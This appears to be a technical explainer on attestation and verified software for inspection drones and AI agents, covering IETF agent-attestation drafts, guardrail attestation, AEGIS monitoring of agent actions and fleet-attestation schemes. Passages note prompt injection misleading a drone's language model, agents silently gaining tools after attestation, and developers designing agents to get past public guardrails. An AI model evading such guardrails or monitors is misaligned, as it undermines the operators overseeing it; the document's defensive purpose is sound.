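The behaviour of some software can be predicted by methods other than testing. In 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter using methods that exclude whole classes of bugs. They also used seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. Professional attackers who had the source code could not take over the quadcopter remotely.

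With software like this, attestation can show that a device has a proven property. Suppose someone has proved that the camera program on a drone can never write to the flight controller's memory. If the proof applies to program files with particular hashes, and attestation shows that a drone is running those files, the drone has this property. Like the DICE⋆ proofs, this proof covers every input but assumes working hardware, so there is no failure rate left to estimate for the software. The proof also has to cover the compiled program, because the device measures that and not the source code.

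The guarantee covers only what the specification describes. Protecting the flight controls from the camera program does not make the drone better at finding cracks. Nobody has a complete definition of a cracked insulator in terms of pixel values, so the vision model cannot be proved to detect them correctly.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. It notes that systems based on explicit rules are often easier to verify, while learned systems typically cope better with large and complex tasks. In one case study, researchers verified aspects of an underwater vehicle's control system and of the neural networks that interpret its sonar as it follows a pipe, which shows that learned components can be partly verified. In another, on a robotic arm for catching space debris, experiments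 on physical equipment revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

A designer can get some of the benefit by putting a small verified program around an unverified model. In the drone, this program could reject any flight plan that passes within 10 metres of a power line. The program's hash would support the claim that the drone never accepts such a plan, even if an injected instruction misleads the language model. The claim would still depend on an accurate map, and the drone would need an accurate position reading to keep to the plan in flight.

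### Attestation claims for AI agents

An *AI agent* uses a model to choose actions and uses software tools to carry them out. Its model, prompt and tools can change while the operating system stays the same, so several groups want to include them in the evidence.

Some of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months at most. The four below are individual proposals, not IETF standards:

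- Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in Agentic AI Systems*, propose claims about what an agent can do and which policies limit it. The June 2025 version expired on 15 December 2025.
- Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, add claims about an agent's model, training data and permitted interfaces. This draft expired on 27 August 2026, and no later version seems to have followed.
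- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a signed receipt that links a model to hashes of its input and output. The March 2026 version expired on 13 September 2026.
- Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, links signed records of an agent's actions to evidence from the hardware. Each record includes the authority for the action and its outcome. The draft is valid until 4 March 2027. A related paper, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), lists a software imitation of a TPM among its tools.

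The claims proposed by Messous and colleagues need different kinds of support. The draft recommends that a lower layer measure the model file, as the drone's operating system can do for the vision model. But claims about an agent's data retention policy, or the privacy setting its developer used in training, are only statements. A signature shows who made such a statement but does not prove that the agent deletes its data. If the agent uses a model on someone else's server, it may be able to give only the model's name, which the verifier then compares with an endorsement from the provider.

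The draft also advises hashing the stored file instead of the copy in memory, which makes it easier to compare the hash with a published value but leaves memory faults undetected.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs. So far, the monitor exists only as a simulation, without signed reports or measurements of the host computer. If the agent passes a request to other agents, the monitor does not check those agents.

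*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent can pass hardware attestation and then silently acquire a new tool, so checking it only at the start is not enough. The paper proposes tying the agent's certificate to a hash of its list of skills. A similar scheme for the drone could require a new approval whenever its language model gains a plug-in.

Other proposals attest the safeguards around an agent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent inside a protected virtual machine together with a *guardrail*, a program that checks the agent's inputs and answers. The signed report covers the guardrail's code and the answer but not the agent, so the developer can keep the agent's design private. The protected machine took 25% to 38% longer to run the guardrail and generate an answer, and producing the report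 added about 0.1 seconds.

Every simulated change to the guardrail, the attestation report or the answer caused verification to fail. But one guardrail missed 46% of unsafe content in an accuracy test. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail code and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation report as proof of safety.

*Attestation is All You Need* proposes AEGIS, a system that provides evidence about the actions of agents on shared high-performance computers. AEGIS derives limits from the job the user authorised, then attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster, since several agents might each do something harmless that adds up to a violation.

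This approach could detect when an unmodified agent exceeds its authority, which a hash of the agent's model cannot do. The drone's job might allow it to fly within a certain area, photograph listed insulators and make one upload to the power company. Evidence of an upload to any other address would then show a violation. But the drone could obey all these limits and still report a cracked insulator as sound, because the limits cover where it goes and what it sends, not whether its judgement is correct.

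## Using attestation results to permit actions, in time and across fleets

Before letting the inspection drone into the airspace over the substation, the traffic service combines the verdict with facts the verifier doesn't have, such as the drone's position and speed and the other aircraft nearby. If it approves the flight, it issues a clearance. The clearance should name the drone's key, the permitted area and actions, and an expiry time, so that nobody can use it for another drone, in another place or after it expires.

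### Three reasons to refuse

A yes-or-no gate grants the clearance if the latest verdict is good and refuses it otherwise. Nikou and colleagues point out that such a gate blurs three different problems:

- The software failed the integrity check.
- The software passed, but the evidence is now too old to rely on.
- The decision is correct but comes too late to be useful.

A gate that looks only at the latest verdict misses the second problem completely and grants the clearance.

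The researchers replace the gate with a rule that has three conditions. Integrity must pass, and neither of these margins may be negative:

Response margin = D − (time of decision − time of request)

Freshness margin = F − (time of decision − time of evidence)

D is the time left before the vehicle reaches the point where it needs the permission. At constant speed, D is the distance to that point divided by the speed. F is the maximum age of evidence that the policy accepts.

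Suppose the drone is 60 metres from the substation's boundary and flying at 15 metres per second, so D is 4 seconds. The traffic service has set F to 10 seconds. Four requests could then turn out as follows:

| Integrity | Age of evidence at request | Time to decide | Response margin | Freshness margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | Permit |
| Fail | 3 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | Deny: integrity |
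| Pass | 9.8 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | −0.3 s | Deny: stale |
| Pass | 3 s | 5 s | −1 s | 2 s | Deny: late |

Each kind of refusal needs a different remedy. After an integrity failure, someone has to examine the drone. If the evidence is stale, the traffic service can request new evidence and decide again. If the decision was late, the drone should ask sooner or fly more slowly. When more than one condition fails, the rule reports the integrity failure first, then staleness, then lateness.

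This order can hide late decisions. If F were 4 seconds instead of 10, the last request in the table would be stale as well as late, because its evidence would be 8 seconds old at the decision. Nikou and colleagues show that a late request is always stale too when its evidence predates it and F is no longer than D. The operator would then look for a fault in the evidence when the problem was a slow network. Evidence produced in response to the request avoids this, because it can still be fresh when the decision is late.

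### A test with an emergency vehicle

Nikou and colleagues applied their rule to an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for right of way. The vehicle and the intersection existed only in a driving simulator called CARLA, but the security equipment was real. A small ESP32 microcontroller played the part of the vehicle's on-board unit. The roadside unit was a Linux computer with a TPM, and Keylime checked its integrity measurements. Each request went through five steps:

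1. The simulated vehicle entered a zone in front of the lights, and the simulator sent a signal to the microcontroller.
2. The microcontroller replied with its hardware address and a newly computed hash of its firmware.
3. The roadside unit looked up both values in a table of registered vehicles.
4. The roadside unit asked Keylime for the latest verdict on the roadside unit itself, and for the time of the evidence behind it.
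5. If the checks succeeded, the simulator changed the light.

Step 4 is there because an intruder who altered the roadside unit could give anyone a green light. Keylime collected new evidence about the roadside unit every 2 seconds and could be set to tolerate gaps of up to 10 seconds. The vehicle's hash was new at each request, so only the evidence about the roadside unit could be out of date.

In fifty trials on a quiet network, a complete decision took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% took no more than 559 milliseconds. The query to Keylime took only 33 milliseconds of the average. The roadside unit refused an unregistered microcontroller. It also refused a registered one after the researchers modified a file that Keylime was checking on the roadside unit.

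### How far ahead a vehicle must ask

The researchers used these timings to calculate the shortest distance at which a vehicle can usefully make its request. Suppose Keylime collects evidence every T seconds, and the request arrives a fraction φ of the way through that interval. The evidence is then φT seconds old. If the decision takes L seconds, the evidence is φT + L seconds old by the end.

Nikou and colleagues chose a strict freshness limit, equal to the time the vehicle has left. A vehicle at distance d and speed v has d/v seconds, so the request succeeds if

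φT + L ≤ d/v

Because L varies, they replaced it with Q, the time within which 95% of the trials finished. Rearranging gives the shortest distance:

d = v(Q + φT)

A vehicle travelling at 110 km/h covers 30.56 metres per second, and Q is 0.559 seconds.

| Evidence | Calculation | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always fresh | 30.56 × 0.559 | 17 m |
| 2-second interval, request halfway through | 30.56 × (0.559 + 1) | 48 m |
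| 2-second interval, request at the end | 30.56 × (0.559 + 2) | 78 m |
| 10-second interval, request at the end | 30.56 × (0.559 + 10) | 323 m |

The age of the evidence therefore matters much more here than the decision time. The researchers also tried 60 combinations of four distances, three speeds and five points in the interval. They counted a combination as workable if at least 95% of the measured decision times met the conditions. At the configured interval of 2 seconds, 46 of the 60 were workable, compared with 24 at 10 seconds.

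If every decision took five times as long and the interval stayed at 2 seconds, 27 combinations would be workable. The longer interval has an effect of similar size, but an operator can shorten the interval in a settings file, while faster decisions may require new equipment.

The formula doesn't include the time needed to act on the decision. A real traffic light controller has to receive the command and clear the crossing traffic first, and a drone that gets a refusal needs room to stop. Suppose the drone approaches at 15 metres per second, the traffic service decides as quickly as the roadside unit did, and the evidence may be 10 seconds old. The formula gives 158 metres. If the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 37.5 metres to stop, so it should ask at least 196 metres before the boundary.

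The traffic service could instead send a nonce when the request arrives. This would remove the wait for old evidence but add the time the drone takes to sign. If the whole exchange took 1.5 seconds, the drone would have to send its request 60 metres before the boundary, including the braking distance. The measurements in the new evidence would still date from the drone's last boot.

### Limits of the test

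These distances come from one test platform, with a single vehicle at constant speed and an ordinary network instead of vehicle radio. The platform used a TPM, and a device with DICE may take more or less time to produce its evidence.

The check on the vehicle was weak because the microcontroller has no hardware root of trust, so altered firmware could send the expected hash. Anyone can also spoof a hardware address. A DICE chain would make the claim harder to fake, although signing would make the decision take longer.

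The researchers ran only seven trials on a congested network and kept only summary figures. The average decision took 539 milliseconds, 27% longer than on the quiet network. A statistical test supports the conclusion that congestion slows decisions, but seven trials are too few to show by how much.

The hardware trials also did not produce all four outcomes. The researchers calculated the stale cases from Keylime's interval because its timestamps are accurate only to one second. In the tightest case, a vehicle 20 metres away at 110 km/h, the decision must be made within 655 milliseconds. The slowest decision took 624 milliseconds on the quiet network, so none there was late, and 656 milliseconds on the congested network, just over the limit.

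### Keeping the decision outside the attested machine

In the test, the program that collected the measurements, the verifier and the program that acted on the verdict all ran on the roadside unit. The refusal after the file change shows this arrangement detects tampering as long as the program that acts on the verdict is intact. An intruder who controlled the whole computer could ignore the verdict and turn the light green. The TPM protects the signed measurements but cannot make a compromised computer act on them.

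Nikou and colleagues suggest either moving the verifier to a separate computer or having the signal controller obtain the verdict itself and refuse commands if none arrives. The second option seems safer, because a compromised roadside unit may still be able to command the light if only the verifier moves.

In general, the component that acts on a verdict must be outside the machine being attested, so the drone's own flight software should not be the only thing that enforces a refused clearance.

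A refusal is harder to enforce in airspace than at a traffic light, because there is no barrier to keep closed. An altered drone can fly over the substation without permission, and the traffic service can only warn other aircraft and alert the operator and the power company. A refusal is more effective when the drone needs something from another party. For example, a launch pad can stay locked, and the power company can reject the drone's photographs.

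### Checking a whole fleet

A manufacturer may want to know the state of all five hundred drones at once, for instance after somebody discovers a serious bug. In *ESAU*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.53 seconds for one attestation on a Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM. At that speed, checking five hundred devices one after another would take more than four minutes, not counting message delays.

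A verifier can check many devices in parallel if it can reach each of them directly. *Swarm attestation* is for large networks, including those where some devices can communicate only through their neighbours. Hsu and colleagues credit a design called SEDA with introducing it. SEDA arranges the devices in a tree. Each device collects the answers from the devices below it, combines them with its own and passes the result up. The device at the top then sends one report to the verifier.

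ESAU also uses a tree and combines the devices' message authentication codes with the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕. This compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose three drones produce the codes 3a5c, 91e7 and 0f24:

3a5c ⊕ 91e7 ⊕ 0f24 = a49f

The verifier receives a49f and each drone's firmware hash. It recomputes the three codes and checks that they combine to a49f. If they do, it can compare each hash with its list and identify any drone with the wrong software.

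But if one code is wrong, the combined value does not match, and the verifier cannot tell which drone's code it was. One compromised drone could invalidate the report for its whole group. Hsu and colleagues suggest using logs and checking devices in batches to limit the damage.

In a simulation of 100,000 devices, ESAU took 3.2 seconds when each device had two others directly below it and 1.7 seconds when each had eight. These figures may be optimistic, because a tree of that size needs 17 layers with two branches per device, or seven with eight. The same paper gives 5.3 seconds for a single path with only five layers, up from 0.9 seconds with one layer.

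Hsu and colleagues plan a full check every 30 to 60 minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres per second could cover 27 to 54 kilometres between checks. The checks can help the manufacturer plan repairs, but a traffic service needs newer evidence before it grants a clearance.

### Checking every device at the same moment

A fleet report can also mislead because it combines checks from different times. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) gives an example with two devices. Device A passes its check, an intruder takes it over, and then device B passes. The verifier has two good results and wrongly concludes that both devices are sound.

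TRAIN makes the devices attest at almost the same moment. If they have synchronised clocks, the verifier's request specifies the exact time to attest. Otherwise, each device waits for the time the request should take to get from it to the bottom of the tree. If each step takes 20 milliseconds and the tree has five layers, devices in the first layer wait 80 milliseconds and those in the fifth attest immediately.

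TRAIN can use RATA's record of memory changes to keep each check short. The verifier sorts the devices into those that passed, those that failed and those that did not reply. A drone may fail to reply only because its battery is flat or a hill is blocking its signal, so the last group needs separate treatment.

### Sleeping devices and lost links

TRAIN needs the network to stay connected throughout a check. *SCRAPS*, by Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues, presents a scheme for devices that lose their connection or sleep to save power. The scheme uses *publish-subscribe* messaging, in which a device sends its data to an intermediary called a broker, which passes it to all subscribers.

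In SCRAPS, the verifier is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. A check works like this:

1. The device wakes up and asks the program whether anyone has requested a check.
2. If so, the program returns the identifier of the newest block in the record, which serves as the nonce.
3. The device measures its software, signs the measurement and the block identifier, and sends them back. It can then go to sleep again.
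4. The program compares the measurement with the manufacturer's reference value and stores the result.
5. Subscribers read the stored result whenever they need it, even while the device is asleep.

Many subscribers can share one result, so the device does not have to answer each of them. The result loses value with age. In the simulations, a device was fully trusted for five minutes after a successful check. Its score then fell gradually to 0.8 after ten minutes, when the result expired and the device's status became "pending". A device that fails its check is marked "untrusted".

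The manufacturer sets the first period according to how long it thinks an attacker would need to compromise the device. That time is hard to estimate. An attacker with a prepared exploit might need less than a second, so five minutes of full trust could be too long for a drone.

On the NXP LPC55S69, the chip in which Oxide found the ROM flaw, measuring the software took 1.75 seconds and preparing the signed report took another 0.36 seconds. On a much slower 8-bit ATmega chip, the two steps took 34.5 and 5.6 seconds. In simulated networks of up to 25,000 devices, the time before most queries could reuse a stored result stayed nearly constant as the network grew.

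When a device has no reliable link, the verifier can go to it. *Optimizing Age of Trust and Throughput in Multi-Hop UAV-Aided IoT Networks* (Luo, Chin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a drone that lands beside remote sensors and connects to them by cable. A check may take several minutes, during which the sensor cannot forward data. More frequent checks reduce the *age of trust*, the time since a device's last check, but interrupt service more often. In a simulation, a flight schedule based on machine learning reduced the average age of trust by 88% and the data throughput lost to checks by 30%.

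A missing reply can also indicate physical tampering, because opening a device usually takes it offline for a while. Hsu and colleagues describe a scheme called DARPA (unrelated to the US research agency) in which neighbouring devices exchange regular "heartbeat" messages and report any that stop. This might detect a captured drone, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a drone flew out of range. Petzi and colleagues note that such schemes require devices to be always available.

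### Trust in intermediaries

Fleet schemes reduce the verifier's work by passing evidence through other parties. Cryptography can stop these parties from forging a result, but they may still be able to block or observe one.

| Intermediary | What it can do | What the scheme assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring devices in a tree | Drop, delay or spoil other devices' answers | Malware cannot read the attestation keys |
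| ESAU's cloud service | See the owner's list of devices and their firmware hashes | The service is curious but follows the protocol |
| SCRAPS's brokers | Drop or delay messages | Brokers cannot forge a device's signature |
| SCRAPS's blockchain | Reveal results to other users | Enough of the computers that maintain it are honest |

In ESAU, the owner sends each device a nonce that the cloud service cannot read. The owner can then check that the service did not invent the results. In SCRAPS, a subscriber queries several of the blockchain's computers, so a single dishonest one cannot easily give a false answer.

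A public record also shows attackers which drones run old firmware. Drones in a formation can avoid a central record by checking one another directly, as in DIAT, but each drone then has to know what evidence to expect from its neighbours.

### Responding to a failed check

Refusing a new clearance leaves the drone where it is, but withdrawing clearance from a drone already over the substation forces it to change course or land, which may be more dangerous than letting it finish. The response should therefore depend on what the drone is doing as well as on the attestation verdict.

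| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new permission | The drone is on the ground or can wait outside the area | An urgent job is delayed |
| Reduce the drone's authority | The fault affects only some functions | Compromised software ignores the limits |
| Land at a safe site | The flight software may be compromised, and a trusted component can still control the descent | The landing causes injury or lets an attacker take the drone |
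| Continue and raise an alarm | Stopping would be more dangerous than continuing | An intruder stays in control for longer |

If only the camera's firmware fails attestation, it may be enough to reduce the drone's authority. The drone can fly home as planned while the power company discards its photographs. If the flight software fails attestation during a flight, the traffic service should grant the drone no further permissions and clear the airspace around it. The operator then has to decide whether landing early would be safer than flying home.

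Shrestha and colleagues describe emergency procedures that either recover the drone so it can continue or land it as safely as possible, given nearby people, buildings and aircraft. The procedures may also erase sensitive flight data, which would protect the power company's photographs if a stranger found the drone first.

An attacker may want a drone to land. According to Shrestha and colleagues, an attacker captured a US military RQ-170 drone by jamming and falsifying its GPS signals to force it down. If every failed check triggered an automatic landing, an attacker could capture a drone by making a check fail at the right place. The operator should choose landing sites in advance and require a signed command for any non-emergency landing.

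Compromised flight software might not carry out that command, but a flight controller on a separate chip still could. Another option is GAROTA, a hardware design that Frolikov and colleagues use in TRAIN. It guarantees that a small trusted task runs when a timer expires or a network command arrives, even if malware controls the rest of the chip. If something interrupts the task, GAROTA resets the chip and runs the task first after the restart. As with the Lazarus watchdog, this reset must not stop the motors.

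### False rejections

Even a low error rate produces frequent errors in a large fleet. Suppose five hundred drones each request ten clearances a day, and 0.1% of checks on healthy drones fail by mistake. The traffic service would wrongly refuse about five requests a day. If an intruder compromised one drone every hundred days, only about one alarm in five hundred would be real.

Repeating a failed check helps if the cause is random, such as a corrupted message. Two independent failures in a row would occur in about one request in a million, or once every 200 days. But if the manufacturer forgets to publish the reference value for a new release, every updated drone will fail every check. An automatic landing rule could then force much of the fleet to land at once.

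When the verifier reports a hash as unknown, the operator should first find out whether the manufacturer has just released an update. The traffic service can refuse new clearances in the meantime, since this is easy to reverse. Ordering drones out of the air is harder to reverse, so it requires stronger evidence, such as a match with known malware or signs that the drones are behaving strangely.

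### Deliberate denial of service

An attacker who cannot forge evidence can still cause refusals by making the evidence late. In the emergency vehicle test, the researchers congested the network with about 17,000 messages a second. They did not attempt an attack, but an attacker could use such traffic to make a vehicle miss its deadline. Refusing the request would prevent an unauthorised green light, but a genuine ambulance would have to slow down for a red one.

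False attestation requests can also overload a small device. Frolikov and colleagues give the example of an 8 MHz microcontroller that needs about 450 milliseconds to compute a message authentication code over 4 kilobytes of program memory. A few false requests a second would occupy it completely.

TRAIN lets devices reject false requests with little computation by using a one-way chain like the one used for version-bound keys. The verifier starts with a secret, hashes it many times and gives the final value to every device. With its first request, it reveals the value just before the final one. Each device hashes this once and checks that the result matches the value it has. An attacker cannot work out the next value in advance, and the devices don't have to verify a digital signature, which is slow.

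Neither TRAIN nor ESAU protects against an attacker who jams the radio link, so the drone needs a plan for when it receives no verdict. It should request clearance while it still has room to stop, wait outside the boundary if no answer comes, and turn back while it has enough battery to get home. If it loses the link while over the substation, it can follow an exit route that the traffic service approved before takeoff.
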